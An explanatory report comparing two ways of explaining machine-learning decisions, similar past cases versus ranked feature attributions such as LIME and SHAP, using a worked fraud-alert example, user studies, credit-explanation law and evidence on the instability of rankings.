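# Explaining a model's decision by similar past cases or by ranked features

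## What each kind of explanation tells the user

A machine-learning model that scores payments, scans or loan applications usually gives its user a number without reasons. Researchers in explainable AI have developed many ways to present the reasons, and this report compares two. A feature ranking lists the pieces of information about the present case in order of how much each affected the model's output. A case-based explanation shows one or more similar past cases and how they turned out.

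In an invented example, a bank's model gives a transfer of €9,400 a fraud score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an analyst has to decide whether to block it. A ranked explanation starts from the average payment's score of 0.02 and shows how much each feature changed it. The large amount added 0.41, the new payee 0.33 and the late hour 0.09, while the age of the account subtracted 0.04.

Suppose the software instead explains the same alert with a past payment. In March the model scored a transfer of €8,900 to a new payee at 0.78, for much the same reasons. An analyst phoned the customer and confirmed that it was a legitimate payment to a roofer.

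The ranking shows the analyst how much each feature contributed to the score, to two decimal places. But it would look the same whether or not the transfer was fraudulent, because it doesn't depend on how this payment or any particular earlier one turned out. The March payment adds a fact from outside the model, what actually happened the last time the model reacted like this, but it gives the analyst much less idea of why the model reacted. It is also only one payment. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) describe a tool they built for fraud analysts at a major Dutch bank, which retrieves several similar payments and plots them as points, coloured by what each proved to be. If many of the closest ones were false alarms, the analyst has reason to doubt the new alert. Eight legitimate payments out of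 ten would be stronger evidence than the March payment alone.

### Terms

A feature is one piece of information about a case that the model takes as input, such as the amount of a payment. The model output is what the model computes from the features. Here it is the fraud score, and the bank raises an alert when the score is above some threshold. The outcome label is what a case turned out to be, regardless of what the model predicted. The March payment has an output of 0.78 and the outcome label "legitimate", so it is a false positive. Today's transfer has no outcome label yet, which is why an analyst is looking at it. Labels can also be numbers. In the running example in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), a neural network predicts the price of a house, and the explanation consists of comparable houses with their recorded prices.

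A feature attribution is a number for each feature of the present case that says how much it raised or lowered the output. In the most common family of methods the attributions add up. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the SHAP method, write this as

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

where f(x) is the output for case x, M is the number of features, φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and φ₀ is the base value, the output one would expect while knowing nothing about the case. In the fraud alert φ₀ is 0.02 and the four attributions sum to 0.79. Sorting the attributions by size gives the feature ranking. The sign matters as much as the size. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate their method LIME with a model that predicts flu: sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and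 the absence of fatigue counts against it.

An attribution describes the model, not the world. If "new payee" has a large positive attribution, the score rose because the payee was new. This doesn't mean that new payees cause fraud, or that the customer could make the payment safer by sending it to an existing one. *FADO* (2026) explains that, for tabular data, ordinary attribution shows which features a model uses for its predictions, but finding out which features to intervene on takes a separate causal analysis. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls confusing attribution with causation a major source of misinterpretation when the stakes are high.

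Software that explains a decision by similar past cases picks them from a store called the case base. A distance function calculates how similar two cases are, and the nearest neighbour is the past case at the smallest distance from the present one. Weerts and colleagues assume a case base in which every payment has a verified outcome. In some fields, such as money laundering, investigators never learn the truth about many cases, and the tool should mark those cases as unverified. Many papers say "example-based" instead of "case-based". *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) treats the terms as synonyms and traces the idea to legal precedent, where lawyers cite both cases that were decided in their favour and cases that were not.

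Both explanations of the fraud alert are local: they explain one decision. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. A feature that matters a great deal on average may still contribute nothing to a particular alert. Ribeiro and colleagues connect the distinction between local and global explanations to two kinds of trust: trusting a prediction enough to act on it, and trusting a model enough to deploy it.

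Local explanations can still expose a fault in the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on data held back from training. The ranking for a single message put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The fault did not show in the accuracy figure, and a similar past message would probably not have revealed it either, because a reader shown two messages about atheism would attribute the resemblance to their content.

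### What an explanation can draw on

Dodge (2022), in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, distinguishes the two kinds of explanation by treating each case as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. An explanation can then draw on three things: the decision boundary, which divides the points the model would flag from those it would let through; the present case, which is a point on one side of that boundary; and the training data, which are the past cases the model learned from.

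Dodge sorts several styles of written explanation by what they describe. A sensitivity explanation, such as that the prediction would have been the opposite if the defendant had been in his thirties, relates the model's decision boundary to the present case. An explanation by input influence, which puts plus or minus signs beside each range of prior offences, describes the boundary directly. A case-based explanation relates the present case to the training data and, in his account, makes essentially no use of the boundary. One of his examples states that the training set held ten people identical to the defendant, of whom six reoffended. Anyone with access to the records could write that sentence without examining the model, and his wider objections to the format stem from this.

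Feature rankings such as those from LIME and SHAP describe the present case and, with LIME, the model's decision boundary near it. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour close to the present case, which approximates the boundary there with a straight line. SHAP explains the output rather than the boundary, so an analyst who knows that the amount added 0.41 to the output still doesn't know how small the transfer would have had to be to avoid the alert. SHAP rankings include past data only as an average, the base value from which the attributions start. They don't show individual past cases or outcome labels.

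Leake (2022) argues in *Case-Based Explanation*, a reply to Dodge, that whether a case-based explanation ignores the model depends on how the software finds the case. If the software searches by a criterion tied to the factors the model used, the retrieved case also carries some information about the model's processing. Dodge's description holds if the criterion is unrelated to those factors. Leake is right. For example, the software picked the March payment because the model had scored it for much the same reasons as the present transfer.

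| Explanation | Decision boundary | Present case | Past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ranking | Yes, the model's behaviour around the present case | Yes | Only as an average to compare with |
| Past case with similar feature values | No | Yes | Yes, with outcome labels |
| Past case that the model treated alike | Indirectly, through the choice of case | Yes | Yes, with outcome labels |

### Which past cases count as similar

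Two other formats look much like a similar past case on the screen. A class prototype is a case that represents its class well, such as a textbook account takeover, and it may have little in common with the current payment. An invented counterfactual is the current case with some values changed until the model's decision flips, for instance the same transfer at €1,200. It has no outcome label because nobody made that payment. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, survey example-based formats but limit themselves to "natural" examples, which come straight from the data, partly because generated ones are often implausible when the data are images.

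Researchers disagree about whether a similar case must also have the same result as the present one. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for lay users, defines similar examples by their features alone and lets the predictions differ. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, require at minimum that the closest training case belong to the class the model predicts for the present one. Otherwise, they argue, the user could read something absurd like "this is a cat because a similar picture was a dog".

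The March payment would fail that test, since the model predicted fraud and the payment was legitimate. Yet it is the most useful thing on the analyst's screen. Hanawa and colleagues want similar cases to support the prediction, while Weerts and colleagues want them to help the user decide whether to believe it. If a tool is meant to help with that decision, filtering out the disagreeing cases removes the ones that could warn the user of a mistake.

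The word "similar" itself covers three relations, and they often pick out different cases.

Two cases can be similar in their features, such as the amount, hour and account. Most users will assume this is what "similar" means, but it doesn't account for how the model treats the cases. Weerts and colleagues show the problem with a decision tree that first splits payments by whether the amount exceeds $10,000. Two payments that differ only by a few dollars, one on each side of that line, go down different branches, and the model may then handle them quite differently.

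Two cases can also be alike in how the model treated them. Weerts and colleagues measure this by comparing SHAP values, so payments count as close when the same features pushed their scores in the same directions by similar amounts. For a neural network, one can compare internal activations instead. Cases that are close in this sense may not look alike to a person, and when they do, the user may focus on the wrong resemblance. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person assumes the colour matters but the model used the shape.

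Finally, a past case can be influential in training. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses the usual definition of influence, which is how the model's output would change if a training example were removed or given a different weight. An influential case need not resemble the case being explained. Poché and colleagues explain that the standard estimate of influence gives extra weight to training cases that the model fits badly, so outliers can dominate it. A similar case may also have had no influence on the model. For example, Weerts and colleagues include test data as well as training data in their case base, and a payment from the test data played no part in forming the model.

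Hanawa and colleagues measured how much these relations differ. They ranked training cases by closeness to a test case, once with a trained model and once with a randomly initialised one. Distances between raw inputs give the same order both times because they don't depend on the model. They also checked how often the top-ranked training case belonged to the class the model had predicted. On average, it did so 88% of the time with distances between activations in the network's last hidden layer, 62% with distances between raw inputs, and 37% with the classic influence function. A builder who labels the most influential training cases "similar cases" will therefore often baffle users.

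The same gap between relevance and effect appears in language models. *LoRIF* (2026) compares ways of tracing a model's answer back to its training text. On OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, an AI judge rated passages found by internal similarity as more relevant than those from one of the influence-based methods. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on the retrieved passages, the ones from the similarity search raised the probability of the answer less. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe a system that retrieves training text the model represents in a similar way to its output, and they state that they make no claim about influence. In an interface, introducing past cases with "the model decided this because of" is a claim about influence, usually made without evidence.

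### Where the two kinds came from

Case-based explanation is the older idea. It grew out of case-based reasoning, which Roger Schank and his students at Yale developed in the early 1980s as a way of solving a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. By the mid-1990s the field had its own international conference and a standard cycle of four steps: retrieve a case, reuse its solution, revise it, and retain the result. Such a system could explain its answer with almost no extra work, by showing the case it had used.

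Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found that case-based reasoning was first combined with neural networks in 1989, and that cases were first used to explain a network's predictions in 1999. Two groups did this separately that year. In South Korea, Shin and Park extracted the weight a network gave to each feature and used those weights to search for similar cases. In Los Angeles, Caruana and colleagues took a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and looked for the past patient whose hidden-layer activations were closest to the current patient's. Older systems had used cases to produce the answer, but here the case accompanied an answer from another model, and it became an open question whether the case reflected how that model worked.

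Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, used a method that leads directly to feature rankings. They varied the features of the present case, recorded the model's responses, and fitted a linear model to them. They then used the linear model's coefficients to weight the search for a past case. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, reported that simply presenting the nearest neighbour had shortcomings, and argued for choosing cases by how useful they would be as explanations.

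In 2016, LIME used much the same procedure of varying the case and fitting a linear model, but showed the user the coefficients themselves. Keane and Kenny point out that LIME did not cite the Irish work. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. They showed that six existing attribution methods shared the additive form above, and that only one set of such attributions satisfies three conditions they considered desirable. Two years later, Weerts and colleagues applied SHAP to explanation by similar cases, using SHAP values to measure the distance between past payments. Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen and colleagues released in 2026, has both kinds of explanation built in. For a given output, it can rank the input words by the effect of removing them and retrieve the training text that most resembles that output.

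## Choosing an explanation for the question and the person asking

Users need a feature ranking to learn what moved the score in this case, and past cases to learn how similar ones turned out and whether the model was right about them. The analyst with the €9,400 transfer could ask either question. Suppose the customer has paid this payee for years from another account, and the bank's records wrongly list the payee as new. The ranking shows that the score depends heavily on that entry, which past payments might never reveal. But if the records are correct and the analyst wants to know how often such alerts turn out to be fraud, only past payments help.

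An applicant who asks what would have changed the decision needs a sensitivity explanation, such as "with £2,000 more income you would have got the loan", rather than similar past cases or ranked features.

Dodge argues that builders should not explain decisions by past cases unless the model itself uses k-nearest neighbours, which decides by a vote among the k most similar past cases. He gives four reasons: people seem to dislike such explanations, the distance between cases means little, similar cases are weak evidence and sometimes contradict the decision, and the data may be unavailable. Leake replies to each. The strength of these objections depends on who is asking, and Dodge's evidence of dislike comes mostly from lay people who judged the fairness of decisions about somebody else.

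### The decision-maker

Past outcomes help a decision-maker decide whether to follow the model on a new case only if similar cases tend to turn out alike. Leake makes this condition explicit, taking it from case-based reasoning, which requires similar problems to have similar solutions. He expects property valuation to meet it much better than predicting car accidents, which depend largely on chance. He also requires accurate records and a case base that covers the sort of case in question. Before designing any screen, a builder can test whether similar cases turn out alike by predicting the outcome of each past case from its nearest neighbours and counting how often the prediction is right. If the neighbours predict fraud hardly better than the overall fraud rate does, they will mislead an analyst.

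To check whether the model was right about similar cases, the analyst also needs the model's output for each case, along with the outcome label. If the cases come from the training data, the model will look more accurate than it is, because it learned from their labels.

Dodge doubts that distance can pick out the cases that matter. Two cases a small distance apart may get the same decision if they lie far from the decision boundary, but different decisions if they lie close to it. The features also usually leave out things that affect the outcome. For example, an insurer's record of a driver might omit how much she drinks. In chess, by contrast, the board holds everything relevant, so similar positions may well call for similar moves.

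A missing feature can change the order of the neighbours. Suppose the present case is at (0, 0) and three past cases are at A = (2, 2), B = (3, 1) and C = (1, 4). With both features, A is nearest at a distance of 2.8, followed by B at 3.2 and C at 4.1. C becomes the nearest if the bank records only the first feature, and B does if it records only the second.

Leake grants that these difficulties are real, but replies that developers of case-based systems have found workable ways to represent cases in many fields, and that software can explain its similarity measure to the user. This doesn't do much about missing features, since no software can explain the effect of something nobody recorded. Nothing in the bank's data, for example, could have shown that the March customer needed a roofer. Showing several cases helps more, because if an unrecorded feature matters, the neighbours' outcomes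 will usually be mixed, and the analyst will see that. A ranking still describes the model accurately when features are missing, because the model doesn't use them either, but for the same reason it gives the analyst no sign of them.

Dodge objects that a few similar cases are weak evidence because they can't prove a decision right. He thinks they describe the decision's context without justifying it. Worse, they can undermine the decision, as when a model labels a case A but only 10% of the nearby cases are As.

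Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, measured how often similar past cases fail to support a model's prediction. They trained a logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model, to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. It used five features: race, age band, degree of the charge, number of prior convictions, and whether the defendant had juvenile convictions. With 4,222 training cases and so few possible combinations of features, many defendants had exact matches in the training data. The software reported what share of these matches had the outcome the model predicted. For 16% of the test cases, the share was below half, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. For 24%, it was between 45% and 55%, which gave the prediction little support. The two ranges overlap, so between 24% and 40% of the explanations had at least one of these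 problems.

These are useful warnings for a decision-maker, as the March payment was, especially since the model was right about only 67% of the test cases. Dodge counts them as failures of the explanation, but the fault is in the wording, when the software presents the past cases as the reason for the decision rather than as a check on it.

Leake concedes that past cases prove nothing. He claims only that, where his condition holds and the old outcomes are correct, they give some assurance, on average, about the result, though not about how the model reached it. Assurance about the result is most of what the fraud analyst needs.

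### The person affected

Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know whether the lender had the facts right, whether the reasons were fair and what to do next. They can't learn any of this directly from the outcome of another person's loan. Dodge's claim that people dislike case-based explanation has its strongest support in this situation.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote fictional cases about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, each with a bad result for the individual. They explained the decisions in four styles: a list of features with positive or negative weights, which is close to a feature ranking; a sensitivity explanation; statistics about the person's demographic group; and a single similar case. In the insurance example of a similar case, Sarah, aged 35, fails to qualify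 for the cheapest premium. The insurer tells her about Claire, a 38-year-old with similar mileage and share of night driving, who had an accident the following year.

Nineteen people in a British city talked through such cases in a laboratory. Then 325 people took part online in five groups of 65, each of which saw one style, or no explanation, throughout. Another 65 saw all four styles applied to the same person, as though four lenders or insurers had each turned that person down. Everyone rated their agreement with statements about the decision on a five-point scale. The differences between styles were much clearer when people could compare them:

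| Judgement | Each person saw one style | Each person compared all four |
|---|---|---|
| The process was fair | Loans only (p = 0.046) | Loans (p < 0.001), insurance (p = 0.004) |
| The factors were appropriate | p = 0.001 | Loans (p = 0.02), insurance (p = 0.0003) |
| The person deserved the outcome | No significant difference | Loans only (p = 0.0001) |

The similar case consistently scored below the sensitivity explanation, but only occasionally below the other styles. So the study is fairly good evidence that people prefer hearing what would have changed the decision to hearing about a similar case, but much weaker evidence that they prefer a weighted list of features.

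Leake points out that most of the effect depended on side-by-side comparison, while many applications show only one style of explanation. He also cites earlier user studies that favoured case-based explanation. His main reply is that accidents don't meet his condition that similar cases have similar outcomes. One driver can easily have an accident in a year when a similar driver doesn't, so people were right to find the example of Claire unconvincing.

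That reply works for the insurance cases but doesn't obviously cover the loans, where showing a similar case also made refusals seem less deserved. Some participants' remarks suggest a different problem, that people are being judged by what others did. One objected that the lender should look at the applicant's own ability to repay, not at other people who had failed to. Another said that one employee's poor performance after a promotion didn't mean the next would do badly. Some were more comfortable with a judgement based on the applicant's own past behaviour. Evidence that similar cases predict well won't change the mind of someone who thinks it unjust to be judged by a stranger's conduct.

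Dodge and colleagues repeated the comparison with explanations generated from their model for predicting reoffending. Each of 160 American crowdworkers was assigned one style of explanation, judged six defendants and rated the fairness of the software's predictions from 1 to 7. Workers shown past cases gave lower ratings than those shown the weighted list (p = 0.06) or the demographic statistics (p = 0.08), and even these differences emerged only after the researchers adjusted for workers' existing views on machine learning and the use of race. Dodge's later summary, that case-based explanation was "the worst of the bunch", is stronger than these results support. The weighted list was also a global explanation, identical for every defendant, so the study didn't test a ranking of features for the individual defendant.

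The workers' comments are more informative than the ratings. One complained that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom barely half reoffended. Leake's answer to such complaints is that the software should also explain how well its case base covers the case in question.

### What the law requires

People affected by a decision often have a legal right to an explanation, and the law sets its content whatever they would prefer.

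In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explains what counts. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender used a scoring system, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Blaming internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough, according to the text of the rule that the trade association America's Credit Unions quotes in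 *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

This is very nearly a description of a feature ranking. The commentary even suggests two ways to compute one. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of those who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The choice can change the order, as in this invented scorecard:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
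|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 (15 short) | 22 (12 short) |
| Payment history | 20 | 30 (10 short) | 38 (18 short) |
| Income | 15 | 20 (5 short) | 24 (9 short) |

Length of residence comes first by one method and payment history by the other, and the commentary accepts both methods. If a score has a dozen factors and the letter lists only four, the choice of method could also determine which reasons the applicant sees. When the score is a sum of points, as it is here, a factor's shortfall against all applicants equals its SHAP value with the sign reversed, if the builder computes that value against all applicants. More complex models don't assign separate points to each factor. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar, but it doesn't mention SHAP. A builder who starts from a SHAP ranking must remove the features that helped the applicant,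 however large their attributions, because they aren't reasons for refusal.

A similar case could not satisfy Regulation B, which requires a lender to state the principal reasons for denying credit. "Your application resembled that of a customer who defaulted" does not identify any factor. Adding both people's details would list everything they had in common without identifying the principal reasons. If the distance function used features that the model ignored, the denial letter might also cite factors that the lender never scored.

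The European Union's AI Act requires a broader explanation. Under the current text on the European Commission's website, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people have the right to a clear explanation from the deployer, the organisation that used the system, of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes the credit scoring of individuals but not fraud detection.

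The Act doesn't make clear when this duty begins. Its general date of application is 2 August 2026, and Article 86 sets no later date. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed three sections of the Act to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the section that classifies systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until that classification applies. A rejected applicant could answer that the legislators postponed three named sections and did not include Article 86. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed date unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The wording doesn't settle how these provisions interact.

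Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides it for many automated decisions. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, Europe's umbrella consumer group, describes the leading case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An algorithm had rated a woman as too financially unreliable for a phone contract, and the company refused to explain, citing trade secrets among other defences. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company must explain, in intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually used to reach her result. The uncertainty over Article 86 doesn't affect this duty.

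A similar case on its own would almost certainly not meet either European duty. Sarah learns nothing from Claire's accident about the principles behind her own premium or the part the software played. A ranking goes further because it covers the model's contribution to the main elements of the decision, but the deployer would still have to explain whether a person reviewed the output and could overrule it. A past case might still serve the purpose BEUC gives for the right, which is to let people notice errors and discrimination and decide whether to complain. An applicant who learned that the same lender had accepted somebody with nearly identical details would have a much better complaint than one who had only a list of factors.

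### The developer and the auditor

A developer wants to know whether the model works as intended, and a case that merely resembles the present one does little to show that. Leake classifies case-based explanations by whether the search for cases is tied to the model's reasoning and whether the software explains why the case is relevant.

| Leake's variant | Search tied to the model's reasoning | Relevance explained | Can support trust in |
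|---|---|---|---|
| CBE₀ | No | No | An answer |
| CBE_R | No | Yes | An answer |
| CBE_C | Yes | No | An answer or the system |
| CBE_CR | Yes | Yes | An answer or the system |

He rates CBE₀ generously, since a user who doesn't know why the software chose a case can't tell whether the resemblance matters. CBE_R seems a safer minimum, even for trust in a single answer. For a developer, only the two variants tied to the model help much, and a ranking usually shows more directly which features the model relies on.

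Past cases are better than ranked features at exposing faults in the data. In the reoffending study, only a few participants questioned the underlying records, and almost all who did had seen either past cases or demographic statistics. A developer who looks at the ten nearest neighbours of a strange prediction may find that three have the wrong outcome label, which the feature attributions for that prediction would not show.

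Dodge's remaining objection, that the data may be unavailable, also matters least for developers. He imagines a robot that botches a delivery to a customer called Alice. He asks whether she should be able to see previous deliveries, and whether the answer changes if she is a developer. It does, because developers often already have access to the records, while customers have no claim to details about each other. Leake accepts that privacy needs more research, and notes that other kinds of explanation can also leak information, such as what a company's model has learned.

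An auditor has to judge how the model treats people across many decisions. Dodge and colleagues tested this in their study. They found 23 defendants for whom changing only their race reversed the prediction, and showed participants some of these along with unaffected defendants. People rated the affected predictions as less fair under every explanation style, but the gap was wider with sensitivity explanations than with the weighted list (p = 0.02). It was also wider with past cases, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.07). A low fairness rating can therefore mean that an explanation helped people notice an unfair prediction.

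The affected defendants all lay close to the decision boundary, where the model's average confidence was 52%, so matching cases in the training data would tend to have mixed outcomes. Those cases could show that such a prediction was marginal, while the sensitivity explanation showed that the defendant would have received the opposite prediction if he had been white. An auditor looking for racial bias needs the second fact, which neither past cases nor a feature ranking would supply.

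An auditor also can't leave the judgement of fairness to a panel of lay people. A third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral factor, and they didn't rate the model trained on the original data as less fair than a version corrected for racial bias. To find out whether a model makes more mistakes about one group than another, the auditor has to compare its outputs with outcome labels over thousands of cases, because an explanation of a single decision can't show this.

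## Ranking the features of the present case

LIME and SHAP both build a ranking by changing features of the present case, recording how the model's output responds, and dividing the response among the features. They divide it differently, so the same model and the same case can yield different numbers. A fraud model much simpler than the one behind the €9,400 alert is enough to work through both by hand. It takes four features (amount, payee, hour and weekday) and ignores the last two. Its scores are:

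| | Known payee | New payee |
|---|---|---|
| Small amount | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Large amount | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The alert in question is a large transfer to a new payee, with a score of 0.60.

### LIME

LIME takes four steps:

1. Make many copies of the case, each with some feature values changed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original case.
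4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) applied LIME to models that predict whether medical supplies will travel by air or by land and sea. They made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each shipment's data.

In the fraud example only two features matter, so four copies are enough. Suppose the unchanged copy has a weight of 1, a copy with one changed feature has 1/2, and a copy with both changed has 1/4. The best-fitting linear model attributes 0.37 to the amount and 0.32 to the payee. It predicts 0.56 for the alert instead of the true 0.60, because a sum of separate contributions can't reproduce a score that jumps when two features occur together. The builder chooses the weights, and the attributions depend on that choice. With equal weights they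 fall to 0.30 and 0.25, and with weights that drop very steeply with each changed feature they approach 0.50 and 0.45.

### SHAP

SHAP starts from the score of a reference payment, here a small one to a known payee, and changes the payment's features to the alert's values one at a time. The effect of each change depends on which features have already changed, so SHAP averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

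| Order | Amount adds | New payee adds |
|---|---|---|
| Amount first | 0.10 (from 0.05 to 0.15) | 0.45 (from 0.15 to 0.60) |
| Payee first | 0.50 (from 0.10 to 0.60) | 0.05 (from 0.05 to 0.10) |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The hour and the weekday add nothing, whatever order the features are added in, so each gets 0. The attributions sum to 0.55, exactly the rise from 0.05 to 0.60, a match that LIME doesn't guarantee.

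The general formula for the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. M is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are fixed at the present case's values. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in v when feature i is added to S.

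With 30 features there are more than 500 million such sets, so software usually estimates the sum. The common method, KernelSHAP, takes a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, much as LIME does. According to Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the weight of each set is

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weights are largest for very small and very large sets, and the attributions must sum to the difference between the starting score and the actual output. Even the estimate is expensive. Balfaqih and Arief used 400 sets and 25 reference shipments, which meant 10,000 runs of the model for each shipment they explained. For models made of decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP computes exact values much faster.

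LIME and SHAP can disagree even about the sign of a feature's attribution. For one delivery of 7,301 test kits to Nigeria, Balfaqih and Arief found that SHAP gave the quantity a positive attribution in most of their six models, while LIME gave it a negative one. Both were right, because SHAP compared the quantity with that of other shipments, while LIME, in the version they used, estimated what would happen if the quantity rose slightly. A fraud score could produce the same disagreement if it were high for all large transfers but decreased slightly as amounts rose above €9,000. An interface that shows both numbers without explaining the difference will look broken.

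### The reference point

SHAP has to fill in the features it has not yet added, because the model can't run with blanks. The example above used a single reference payment. Most software uses a set of past cases, known as the background data, and averages the model's output over them. Changing that set changes the attributions, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* demonstrates with a model that multiplies two features. One reference point splits the credit evenly, and another gives all of it to one feature. The fraud alert behaves similarly:

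| Reference payments, all to known payees | Starting score | Amount | New payee |
|---|---|---|---|
| All small | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Half small, half large | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| All large | 0.15 | 0 | 0.45 |

The amount ranks first in the top row and second in the other two, although the model and the alert are the same in all three. The top row explains why the alert scored higher than an ordinary small payment, and the bottom row explains why it scored higher than other large transfers. An analyst who handles only large transfers needs the bottom row. The builder should choose the comparison deliberately and state it next to the ranking.

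Some builders choose background data that resemble the present case. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) does this for unusual energy readings. The resulting ranking shows which features distinguish the case from similar ones, but a feature gets an attribution of zero if all the cases share its value, even if that value makes the whole group risky.

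The choice of background data matters much less when the datasets have the same distribution. *RelShap* (2026) describes the difference between using the training data and the full dataset as negligible when their distributions match. It also cites earlier work in which deliberately skewed background data substantially distorted the explanations, so an auditor should ask which data the builder used.

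Versions of SHAP also differ in whether the filled-in values must be plausible given the features already added. The marginal version draws them from the background data regardless, which can produce combinations that never occur. The conditional version draws only values that fit the known features, but it can attribute part of the score to a feature the model ignores. If new payees raise the score and are more common late at night, a late hour raises the expected score and gets a positive attribution, even if the model doesn't use the hour. That would be a serious fault in a letter refusing credit, which may list only factors the lender actually used.

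Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether these choices matter to users. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with one of eight versions of SHAP or with no explanation. The layout stayed the same. The odds that a reviewer called an explanation clear were 52% above average for a version that draws each missing value independently from the data, and 43% below average for one that sets missing features to zero. Three versions, including the conditional one, raised the odds of greater confidence by about 50% to 60% compared with no explanation. None measurably improved accuracy, so a builder can't choose the reference point by asking which explanation users find most convincing.

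A feature's rank can also depend on how the data represent it. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), grouping ages into ranges made the attribution for a 22-year-old's age negligible.

### What a ranking hides

Most of the score comes from the combination of the large amount and the new payee, which the separate attributions of 0.30 and 0.25 hide. Alone, the amount adds 0.10 and the payee adds 0.05. The remaining 0.40 appears only when both are present, and SHAP gives half of it to each. If the analyst learns that the payee is not new, they would expect from the ranking that the score will drop by 0.25, to 0.35, but it drops to 0.15. Listing "large amount and new payee together: 0.40" as a separate item would prevent this mistake.

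Correlated features cause a different problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can at once match the model's own order, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. If two features carry much the same information, one training run can produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run can produce an equally accurate model that relies more on the second. A ranking that is the same for both models must be wrong for one of them, unless it ranks the two features as tied.

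Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They illustrate the problem with a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If the model were retrained 20 times, income might rank first in about half the versions and the debt ratio in the other half, so the main reason given in a refusal letter would depend on a random number.

Correlation alone doesn't make the order a coin toss. The two features must also matter about equally. Caraker and colleagues estimate the share of retrained models that reverse a pair as

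Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Δ is the average gap between the two attributions, σ is the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the amount leads the payee by 0.05 on average and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16% of retrained models will put the payee first. If the gap is three times as large, almost none will.

Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the attributions, which brings reversals below 1% and leaves interchangeable features tied. However, the bank runs only one model, and a lender that must report the factors it scored still needs that model's ranking. The lender can use the other models to find out which features are practically tied and present those together.

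Features with nearly equal attributions can swap ranks even without retraining. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the case fixed and reran SHAP with different random samples of 100 background cases. With a neural network on a large credit dataset, two runs for the same applicant put different features first 42.9% of the time. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two other datasets, the leading feature kept its place in 96% to 97% of runs. Even high-confidence predictions could have unstable rankings, because a little noise can reorder the attributions when all of them are small.

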